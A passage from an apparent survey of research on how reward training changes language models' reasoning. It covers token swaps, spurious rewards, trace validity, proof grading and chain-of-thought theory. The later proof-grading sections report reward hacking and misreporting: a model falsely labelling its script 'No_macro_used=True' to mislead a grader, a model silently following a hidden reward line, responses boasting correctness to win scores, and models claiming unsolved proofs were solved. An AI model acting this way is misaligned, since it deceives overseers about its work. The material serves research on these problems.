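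A team at Alibaba had already seen the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports that reward training left the next-token probabilities almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one training recipe and more than 98% with another. Training the model to imitate written solutions changed the probabilities at far more positions. The team also ran the swap in reverse, and a small number of the base model's tokens lowered the trained model's accuracy to the base model's level.

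Changing a few tokens can still have a large effect, because the base model continues from each changed token. When about 4% of the tokens were borrowed from the trained model, or roughly 250 in an answer of 6,200, the base model's answers grew from about 3,250 tokens to 6,220, nearly the trained model's length.

One AIME problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), which gives families of 67 and 51 pairs. Both include (0, 0), so the correct answer is 117. The base model failed in all 16 attempts, twice by answering 118, the sum of the two families. In one attempt that took some tokens from the trained model, the text reached the same sum. The base model's most probable next token there was the start of a new heading, while the trained model's was "Wait". After "Wait" was used, the base model wrote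 most of a check for overlap, found the shared pair, and answered correctly.

So the base model could carry out the check once something started it. The experiment doesn't show that the base model could find the right moments by itself, because the trained model has to read the text and compute its probabilities at every step, including the 96% where it contributes nothing.

### The opening word

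All 1,920 jointly written answers began with "Alright". When the researchers made the base model start with that word and write the rest alone, it recovered 35% of the gain.

| How the answer is written | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, but taking the base model's own most probable token wherever the two models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
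| Base model, with the trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

The 35% is a rough figure. Starting with "Alright, I", as the trained model usually does, gave only 11.6%, and the base model's accuracy varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. The effect of the later tokens is better established. They added 5.2 points beyond the opening word, with an uncertainty range of 3.1 to 7.6 points.

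In other models, the opening words of a response affect accuracy more. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) forced Olmo-3-7B to begin with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of its reward-trained version. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%, also about level with reward training. In the researchers' own training runs, rewards made these openings several times more likely but changed the model's probabilities little after the first two tokens. Later choices can therefore explain much less of the improvement than Zhang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Qwen3-14B had reward training only on MATH problems, which are easier than AIME problems, so it may have had less to learn.

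In a late stage of Olmo's base training, 83% of the machine-written reasoning traces began with "Okay", a word unrelated to mathematics. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and trained the model again. Starting responses with "Chicken" then gave a score of 37.2% on MATH-500, about the same as "Okay". Without the edit, starting with "Chicken" gave 2.4%, and in one case the model made up a problem about chicken nuggets instead of answering the question.

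The opening therefore cues a kind of document. At least for the first word, this fits Kambhampati's view that the trace serves as an addition to the prompt, and that what the trace means needn't matter. But the text after the cue still has to solve the problem. The result also complicates the claim that base models can reason before any reward training, because Olmo's developers had already trained it on other models' reasoning.

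### Why inserting "Wait" fails

Copying a trained model's habit of writing "Wait" can hurt a base model, because a "Wait" in the wrong place interrupts a solution that was going fine. Zhang and colleagues tried a rule that inserted the word whenever the base model was about to start a heading straight after a formula, and accuracy fell to 4.5%. Another rule inserted it whenever it was among the five most probable tokens. Accuracy was 6.25%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model writes about that many and does well.

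Most of the useful changes don't look like reflection. Among correct answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, about three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Only 2.6% were opening words, pauses or the "Re" of words like "Re-examining". Even when a pause comes in the right place, the final answer may still be wrong. On the AIME problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, a borrowed "Wait" led to a correct doubt about whether the diagonals have to lie along the axes, but the rest of the answer was still based on the assumption that they do, and it was wrong.

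These rules were fixed, and a learned rule for when to pause might do better. But the failures are evidence against the idea that reward training works by making models write more reflective words.

### Sharpening the base model without training

If reward training only makes a base model's likelier solutions even more likely, the same effect should be possible without training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method called power sampling. Power sampling aims to pick a whole answer x with a probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the probability that the base model writes x. They found that α = 4 worked best.

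This differs from low-temperature sampling, the usual way of making a model's output less random. Low-temperature sampling raises the probability of each next token to a power. Suppose a model can write only four answers. One starts with "First" and has a probability of 0.4. The other three start with "Let" and have a probability of 0.2 each.

- Low-temperature sampling compares 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 with 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, so it starts with "Let" about 84% of the time.
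- Power sampling compares 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 with 3 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0048, so it starts with "First" about 84% of the time, because the most probable single answer starts that way.

There are too many possible answers to add up p(x)⁴ over all of them, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes a block of tokens, then goes back to a random point and rewrites the text from there. The software keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours more probable text. After ten rewrites, the model moves on to the next block. This method generates almost nine times as many tokens as usual.

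Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reward training. On programming problems, it beat the reward-trained model, whose reward training covered only mathematics. But low-temperature sampling, a simpler method, reached 69.0% on MATH-500, so most of the gain there didn't require power sampling. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that generating several answers and keeping the best-scoring one often works as well as power sampling or better, and that sharpening helps only when the base model is already fairly good at the task.

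In line with this, Zhang and colleagues found that power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from reward training on MATH-500, but on AIME it did no better overall than always taking the base model's most probable token. It also produced more AIME answers that ended in repetition or never reached a conclusion. Sharpening helps when the base model's most probable solutions are correct, but on hard problems they often aren't. Reward training's gain on AIME must therefore involve more than this kind of sharpening, at least for models of this size and answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

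### When to use a skill

Venhoff and colleagues argue that reward training teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already take. They intervened on a base model's activations instead of its words. First, they used a trained model's activations to sort the sentences in its traces into 5 to 15 kinds. For each kind, they found a set of numbers that makes the base model take that kind of step when added to its activations. The base model writes the answer, and wherever the two models would choose different tokens, the trained model's activations determine which set of numbers to add.

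This steering affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens for the reward-trained models. Choosing the kind of step at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Adding random numbers of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

Recovery averaged 76% but was lower on harder problems. The largest model recovered 94% of the gain on grade-school problems, but 60% and 49% on two sets of competition problems, and the 7-billion-parameter model recovered about half on each of those two sets. On harder problems, reward training may teach more than when to use a few familiar kinds of step, or a dozen kinds of step may be too coarse to capture what it teaches.

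*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that a vector computed from a base model's activations made a reasoning model backtrack more, but didn't make the base model backtrack at all. The base model apparently had the relevant information but didn't use it to backtrack. This resembles Venhoff and colleagues' result for distilled models, where steering the base model recovered little.

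Zhang and colleagues add that reward training tends to change a base model's probabilities most where the model was already uncertain. The base model lacks the right token to write at those points. Learning which token to write is hard to separate from learning "when", because writing "Wait" instead of a heading is also a decision to check the result at that moment.

### Rewards that carry no information

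Test scores can also rise when the rewards have nothing to do with correct answers. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with five kinds of reward:

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
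| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards for wrong answers can help because a wrong answer often comes from mostly correct work. It is harder to explain why rewards assigned by coin toss help, since their effects should cancel out. Shao and colleagues point to the cap that GRPO puts on how far an update can move a token's probability. With a cap of 20% in either direction, for example, random pushes up and down cancel while the probability stays within that range. Once it leaves the range, GRPO ignores any push that would move it further away and applies only those that move it back.

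A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, so training can correct it in either direction. A token that starts at 0.9 has limits at 0.72 and 1.08, but no probability can exceed 1, so training can only correct it upwards. Over many updates, random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. When the researchers removed the limits, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

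Training strengthened this model's habit of writing Python. The model included a program in 65% of its answers and then wrote out the output it predicted, because it could not run code. Those answers were correct 61% of the time, well above the rate for answers without code. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python" was enough to raise its accuracy by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by almost 22. Llama and OLMo models had no useful habit of this kind, and meaningless rewards mostly left them unchanged or made them worse.

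Random and correct rewards both increased the model's use of code at first, but it later declined only with correct rewards, as the model got better at solving problems in words.

### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen models had seen test problems during training. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 test. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8% word for word and answered 2.4% correctly. On a set of newer problems, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly.

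Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic expressions at random, which no training text could have contained. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which eventually outperformed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards didn't reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse. The researchers conclude that random rewards had helped the model recall memorized answers. The comparison is imperfect because they gave partial credit for close answers on arithmetic, and because Python habits learned from competition problems may be less useful there.

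Memorization is probably not the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training models with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens, and this held for OLMo, Qwen and Llama models. The instruction seems to bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of these experiments, lists GRPO's cap, memorized test problems and the strength of the starting model as competing explanations, and describes the question as open.

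A large gain on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that a model has learned to reason better, because a better prompt alone may produce it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by Shao and colleagues, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a standard prompt. Training with random rewards is also a useful control, like a placebo in a drug trial, because only the gain beyond what random rewards produce can come from the information in the real rewards.

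Correct rewards still improve performance by these standards. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the training data of every model Shao and colleagues used, correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Zhang and colleagues' results also remain fairly credible, even though Wu and colleagues found signs of memorization in Qwen3 models too. If recall explained the gain, it should be largest on the oldest problems, but it was 13 points on the 2025 problems and between 5 and 11 on those from 2022 to 2024.

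### From small models to frontier systems

All these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, many of them from the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues claim that reward training brings out existing abilities, but they limit this claim to the amounts of computing power common in open-source work. Zhang and colleagues trained their main model for 460 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

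Frontier developers also combine reward training with training on written reasoning, as DeepSeek did with R1, and Venhoff and colleagues' results suggest that this matters. Steering the base model recovered only about 20% of the gain for QwQ-32B, which learned from written reasoning before its reward training. The figures of 4% of tokens and 90.5% of the gain may therefore be quite different for the strongest models, and so may the balance between abilities the base model already had and those that training added.

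Some of the lessons apply to models of any size. A few early choices can greatly change the answer of any model that writes one token at a time, and memorized test problems can inflate any model's scores. Outsiders can't try token replacement on OpenAI's models without the base models. They could try it on DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, which are both public, if they had enough hardware to run two such large models side by side.

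## Does rewarding correct answers make the steps correct?

Rewarding correct answers improves a model's steps only if sound steps are the most reliable way to reach the answer. Suppose a model can handle a type of question in two ways. If it works through every step, it sometimes slips and gets 70% right. If it writes plausible remarks and then guesses from the question's wording, it gets 80% right. Reward training will favour guessing, so accuracy will rise while the written steps get worse.

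Correct answers with bad steps are common on hard problems. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey, cites ProcessBench, a 2024 test set in which 51.8% of correct answers to olympiad-level problems came with invalid reasoning traces. This figure doesn't show whether reward training raises or lowers that share, which would require comparing a model's traces before and after training.

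### Two measures of a trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, made this comparison with two measures. Causal importance is how much a model's answer depends on its trace. Sufficiency is whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. To measure causal importance, the researchers:

1. let the model write a trace and an answer as usual;
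2. cut the trace off after its first k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to its original answer;
3. compare this with the probability it gives to that answer after the full trace;
4. repeat this for every cut point and average the differences.

causal importance = average, over all cut points, of the difference between the answer's probability after the cut trace and after the full trace

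The difference here is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model asked for 15% of 80 gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.9 throughout its trace, the causal importance is zero. If the probability is instead 0.1 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, the divergence is about 0.53 (using base-2 logarithms) at each cut in the first half and zero after that, so the causal importance, which is the average, is about 0.27.

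To test sufficiency, the researchers delete the answer from the trace, give the rest to a second model, GPT-4o-mini, and tell it to follow the trace and add nothing. They do this once with the question and once without it.

sufficiency = 1 if the second model gives the same answer both times, and 0 if it doesn't

The trace "10% of 80 is 8, half of that is 4, now add them" is sufficient, but "work out the percentage carefully" is not. The measure is lenient because a trace can score 1 even if steps are missing, or if wrong steps point clearly to one answer. A low score is more informative because it means the trace is too vague to check.

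The main experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and 40 kinds of automatically generated puzzle, such as rotating a grid of numbers or solving a small sudoku. Reward training lowered causal importance on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On a task with a series of changes to a grid, accuracy rose while the traces shrank to vague plans. A Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number-placing puzzle, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", the placeholder in its instructions.

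Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Sufficiency fell on 63% of tasks with smaller gains. Traces that were clear and useful at the start tended to stay that way.

The researchers then trained the same model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, answering directly did about 5 points better on average than answering with a trace. On the other tasks, answering with a trace did 18 points better. So where the measures were low, the model had mostly learned the task without using the trace it wrote.

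On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56% with reward training, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42, so these results don't show that reward training generally makes traces useless. The 45-point gain in accuracy also suggests that 50 points isn't a sharp threshold. Whether the model can get the answer without working it out in writing probably matters more. Size seems to matter too, because sufficiency generally rose in a 7-billion-parameter model, while most tasks ended with low scores on both measures in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Causal importance can also understate how much the answer depends on the trace. If a model finds the answer early in its trace and spends the rest checking it, most cuts don't change the answer, and the average is low even though the first part was essential.

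### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues found two ways to improve the traces. The first is a little training on written solutions before reward training. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, they had a stronger model, o3-mini, write step-by-step solutions. They then trained Qwen on the steps, but not the final answers, from 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions. Without this preparation, sufficiency fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1 during reward training. With 64 examples it ended at about 0.65, and with 512 at about 0.75. Causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05.

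Accuracy improved too, from about 30% without any examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples. So a good trace would have helped on these tasks, but outcome rewards alone didn't lead the model to write one. Its early attempts probably contained too few useful traces for the rewards to strengthen.

The second remedy adds one of the measures to the reward:

reward = outcome reward + weight × (causal importance or sufficiency)

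Rewarding either measure with a weight of 1 generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also scored the traces after removing any paraphrase of the question, and the scores still rose. But neither measure requires the steps to be true, so a model could score well on both and still write invalid traces.

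### Checking every step in a maze

To measure validity directly, researchers need traces that a program can check line by line. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues in Kambhampati's group (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025) trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, each with a correct route and a log of the search that found it. The search method, A\*, keeps a list of squares it could explore next and always picks the one with the lowest total of steps taken so far and estimated steps remaining. A program replays the log a model writes. It rejects the log if, for example, it enters a wall, explores a square that was never on the list, or leads to a different route from the one the model gives as its answer.

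The researchers then used GRPO to train two models on new mazes, rewarding correct routes. One model had already been trained on mazes that can contain loops and the other on mazes without them. The last column below is the product of the two before it, which gives the share of all mazes for which both the route and the trace were right.

| Mazes | Stage of reward training | Correct routes | Valid traces among correct routes | Both right |
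|---|---|---|---|---|
| With loops | Start | 56.2% | 81.1% | 46% |
| With loops | Halfway | 82.4% | 65.3% | 54% |
| With loops | End | 89.1% | 43.4% | 39% |
| Without loops | Start | 79.9% | 97.1% | 78% |
| Without loops | End | 89.6% | 98.2% | 88% |

In the mazes with loops, the number of fully correct solutions rose during the first half of training, although a smaller share of the correct routes had valid traces. In the second half, accuracy kept rising, but the number of fully correct solutions fell below its starting level. In the mazes without loops, validity rose slightly. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that reward training doesn't consistently improve trace validity. Reward training also raised the accuracy of models that had learned from traces belonging to other mazes, and none of these models' traces were valid.

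Results may differ between the two kinds of maze because more answers count as correct in one of them. A maze without loops has only one direct route between any two squares, but a maze with loops may have several, and the checker accepts routes that aren't the shortest, so a model can stray from proper A\* search and still earn the reward. If this is right, validity should suffer most on tasks where a model can make mistakes in its steps and still reach an accepted answer. The validity test is also very strict, since one bad line invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens. In addition, these models had never been trained on ordinary text.

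Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that any resemblance between traces and human reasoning might fade as developers train models more heavily on outcome rewards. The mazes with loops fit this prediction, but the evidence from mathematics mostly doesn't. Some of it comes from the same group's *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, in which Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school math problems and had GPT-4o look for errors in its traces, such as false assumptions or miscalculations. GPT-4o found no errors in the traces for about 85% of the problems that the model solved only after training, and for up to 96% of those it solved both before and after. The second figure was higher than the base model's on the same problems.

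The researchers call such traces locally coherent, because steps without an obvious error may still not form a valid argument. GPT-4o was also a poor judge, agreeing with human labels only 57.8% of the time. Still, Wen and colleagues found something similar on AIME problems, where a grader more often accepted the traces that came with a trained model's correct answers. Both results fit the expectation that errors in mathematics rarely cancel out.

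Rewarding each step seems like the obvious solution, but the details matter. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained another half-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems, with a reward for the share of its calculations that matched a reference solution. It reached 63.7% accuracy, compared with 53.8% when they rewarded only answers. They also judged whether the traces were logically sound on a sample of 45 questions:

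| Reward | Sound traces |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56% |
| Final answers only | 40% |
| Steps only | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answers | 60% |

The model rewarded only for its steps wrote long traces that repeated and contradicted themselves, presumably because each calculation could earn credit even if it didn't fit with the others. The sample is too small for precise comparisons, and the difference between 56% and 60% is only about two questions. Still, the result shows that rewarding correct-looking steps doesn't necessarily produce a correct argument.

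### From answers to proofs

A written proof is graded on its steps, so a model can't get full marks with a lucky guess. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) gave 11 reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which are worth seven points each. Every model tried each problem four times, and two experts graded each proof. Leading models already matched top human competitors in contests that ask only for a final number.

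The best model, an updated DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. It came out after the problems were public, so it may have been trained on them. Of the models released earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 10.3 points. The original R1 scored 2.0 and o3-mini 0.9. The seven weakest models produced 168 proofs, and only one earned full marks.

The most common fault was bad logic. Some steps didn't follow, and o3-mini dismissed crucial claims as "trivial". Most of the models were good at algebra. The models almost always wrote that they had solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

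Some of the mistakes look like habits from answer-based training. The models often noticed a pattern in a few small cases and asserted that it always held. This is a good way to find a number, but it doesn't prove the pattern. Many also put a final answer in a box when the problem didn't ask for one. On problem 5, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number satisfied the condition, then boxed only the number 2.

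The study's results show that a model can become very good at finding answers without becoming good at justifying them. But the study didn't compare models before and after reward training, so it can't show that outcome rewards made the proofs worse. Writing an olympiad proof is also harder than finding most contest answers.

### Rewarding the proof

DeepSeek's researchers drew a similar conclusion about their own method. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model rewarded for the proof itself. The researchers first needed a grader that could judge proofs without a reference solution, so they had mathematicians score sample proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a language model, the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict its score. The closer its prediction was to the human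 score, the more reward it received.

This reward had the same weakness as any outcome reward, because the verifier could correctly give a bad proof 0 while citing a fault that didn't exist as the reason. The researchers therefore trained another model to check whether the cited faults were real and justified the score, and made its ratings part of the verifier's reward. That model's average rating of the verifier's criticism rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before.

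Finally, they trained a model to write proofs, each followed by an assessment of its own work:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned score × quality of the self-assessment

The model earns nothing if the format is wrong. The accuracy term is 1 minus the gap between the score the model gives itself and the verifier's score. If the written assessment gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

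| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model therefore gets more reward for admitting a mistake than for hiding it, and more still for fixing it. Before this training, the model tended to declare its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Afterwards, when it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its attempt. When it made 32 attempts at a problem and picked the one it rated highest, the verifier scored that proof much higher than the average attempt.

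For the hardest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then rewrote the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

These results contrast sharply with the USAMO results, but the reward wasn't the only thing that changed. DeepSeekMath-V2 also started from a newer model, and its best scores required a huge amount of computation per problem. The researchers didn't report how a model trained only on answers would have done with the same search. The better self-assessment is stronger evidence for the new reward, because the added term directly rewards it.

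Proof scores have since risen much further. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 USAMO and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, and that human experts reviewed the grades. OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training to show how much of the improvement came from rewarding proofs. A later DeepSeek model using DeepSeek's search method scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam. The competition's own jury marked the work, and the score would have placed the model among the top three human contestants.

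Even so, a model that writes excellent proofs can write bad ones without saying so. *Beyond Benchmarks* also describes a test in which researchers alter theorems from new papers to make the theorems false, then ask models to prove them. GPT-5.4 spotted the problem or admitted it had no proof in only 37.7% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 71.7%. Many models scored below 20%. A false statement has no valid proof, so every proof the models offered must have contained at least one wrong step.

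### When the grader is wrong

Rewarding proofs depends on good graders, and AI graders used to be very bad. When Petrov and colleagues had o3-mini grade the 2025 USAMO proofs, it gave its own proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while human experts gave them 0.9. By 2026, GPT-5.4's grades were within about a point of the human ones for the models compared, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 66% when human experts gave them 47%.

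Telling a grader what to look for can help it. *QED-Nano* (2026) describes training a small model to write proofs, which are graded on a seven-point scheme written for each problem. The scheme gives points for particular intermediate results and lists common mistakes that earn nothing. A partly successful proof earns more than one that makes no progress, so the model has something to learn from even when it never finishes a proof.

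A grader that adds up points can miss a mistake that ruins the whole argument. In an example from *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), a proof set up a network of people and cupcakes wrongly, so applying a valid theorem to it was meaningless. An ordinary AI grader still gave credit for the separate parts. Grading the proof many times and taking a vote didn't help, because the grader kept making the same mistake.

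Models can also learn to influence the grader directly. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, in training with AI-graded checklists, some responses earned high scores partly by stating that they were correct or met the requirements. At one stage of one training run, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2% of prompts. Because those scores were equal, GRPO couldn't favour an honest response over a boastful one on those prompts.

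Anthropic has found cases in which a model's activations pointed to reasoning about a grader that its text never mentioned. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into readable descriptions, and reports what it showed in one training example. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and put the line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the line as a way to mislead it. A careful checker could have caught the false label, but it couldn't have penalized the reasoning behind the label, because none of that reasoning appeared in the text.

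The other case was a deliberately simple test. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without that line, but when the line was included, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

The tool's descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, so they are weak evidence on their own. For the number test, the researchers also changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, converted the edited text back into activations, and used the difference to adjust the model's own activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and random adjustments had less effect. This suggests that information about the reward influenced the answer, although the researchers note that the behaviour was sensitive to the exact wording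 of the prompt.

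## Does the written trace help produce the answer?

A trace can be full of mistakes and still matter to the answer. Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest that it matters more for some problems than for others. The theory of computation partly explains this, because it identifies problems that a language model can't solve for inputs of every length without writing something down.

### Why some problems need written steps

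Nearly all large language models are transformers, which compute each token by passing activations through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can process all the input tokens in parallel, but results only move up the stack, so the model can do only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before. Writing a token gets around this limit because the token becomes new input to the first layer, and the model can build on it in another pass through the whole stack.

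Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone swaps them in pairs:

| Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| 1st and 3rd | C B A D E |
| 3rd and 5th | C B E D A |
| 1st and 2nd | B C E D A |
| 2nd and 5th | B A E D C |

A model that writes down the order after each swap has to make only one swap at a time, however long the list is. A model that answers at once has to combine all the swaps inside its layers. It could combine neighboring swaps in pairs, all at the same time, then keep combining the results in pairs, so a list of 1,024 swaps would take ten rounds. But longer lists need more rounds and the model can't add layers, so if the standard assumptions of complexity theory hold, every model that answers at once fails at some length.

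In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on a version of this task in which each input rearranges five items. Models that answered at once mostly got about 20% right, no better than picking one of the five items at random. Models that wrote each intermediate order solved the task. To test whether the written steps helped only by giving the models more to learn from, Li and colleagues also trained models to predict the same intermediate orders without feeding them back in as input. Those models still couldn't do the task well. The extra training was enough for inputs of moderate length on another task, adding numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 7, which has a good parallel method.

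Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power grows with the number of steps it may write for an input of n tokens:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC⁰, which a fixed number of rounds of parallel work can solve |
| About log n | Little more: it still can't tell whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way streets |
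| About n | Any task of tracking a system with a fixed number of states, such as the cups |
| About n² | The one-way streets too |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

These results assume widely believed conjectures and a slightly idealized transformer. They also concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, and training may never find that setting. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the length of its trace can carry out any computation, and researchers have worked out the minimum number of written steps for several standard problems.

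When a problem needs written steps, the text has to carry information from one step to the next, though not necessarily in readable form. If someone altered one line of the cup table, a model that relied on it would get every later line wrong. But the text may contribute nothing to the answer if the model can solve the problem within its layers, as a large model surely can with "what is 15% of 80?"

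### Dots in place of words

Extra tokens could also help just by letting a model do more computation. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested this in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) with a 34-million-parameter transformer. The model had to find three numbers in a list such that the digits in each place add up to a multiple of 10. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. When the model had to answer immediately, it did badly on longer lists, even with five times as much training. With a row of dots between the question and the answer, it got 100% right.

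The model can use each dot to add up one pair of numbers and then look for a third that completes the sum. A list of 12 numbers has 66 pairs, and no pair depends on another, so the model can handle them all in parallel. The cups are different because each swap acts on the result of the last. A dot is the same token whatever the model has just computed, so it carries no result back to the first layer. Pfau and colleagues point out that even a very long row of dots leaves a transformer within TC⁰.

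Their model learned to use dots only when its training included traces that listed the sums of pairs in a fixed order. Traces in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, weren't enough. Commercial models of the time did no better with dots than without them. William Merrill, who worked on both this experiment and the proofs about written steps, told Quanta Magazine that "there's no guarantee the chain of thought has to be meaningful".

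Some larger models can now use dots without special training. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave DeepSeek-V3 small systems of equations and told it to answer without writing out any working. Adding dots after the question raised its accuracy from 31% to 61%. The gain was much smaller, from 21% to 24%, on questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. There, the researchers could read the first number from the activations over the early dots, the second over later ones, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the activations usually contained both numbers but not the sum.

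To check whether the model used this information, Brauer and colleagues copied the activations over the dots from one system of equations to another. This changed the answer in 35% of cases, but the model gave the other system's answer in only 6%. The intermediate values over the dots formed in the same order as when the model answers immediately, from lower layers to higher ones. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. This fits the theory that dots give a model more room for the same few steps, while written results let it take more steps.

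### Logs from the wrong maze

Unlike dots, a trace about a different problem could mislead a model. Valmeekam and colleagues in Kambhampati's group tested this by training a model on mazes that were each paired with their own correct route but another maze's search log. This model solved 83% of new mazes without loops, compared with 80% for a model trained on the right logs and 10% for one trained only on routes. On mazes with loops, the model trained on the wrong logs solved 89%, compared with 56% for the one trained on the right logs. After reward training, the model with the wrong logs was still ahead on mazes without loops, solving 99.5%, about ten points more than the one with the right logs.

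When the researchers shuffled only some of the logs, accuracy fell at first and then recovered as the share of wrong logs approached 100%. They conclude that the logs help if they are consistent, even if they are wrong. This is plausibly because a model can learn to rely on logs that are always right or ignore logs that are always irrelevant, but either approach sometimes fails when the logs are mixed. A model that ignores the log's content still has thousands of extra tokens over which to compute, as with the dots. It may also learn something about how mazes are laid out by learning to write logs. Comparing the models' scores doesn't separate these two benefits.

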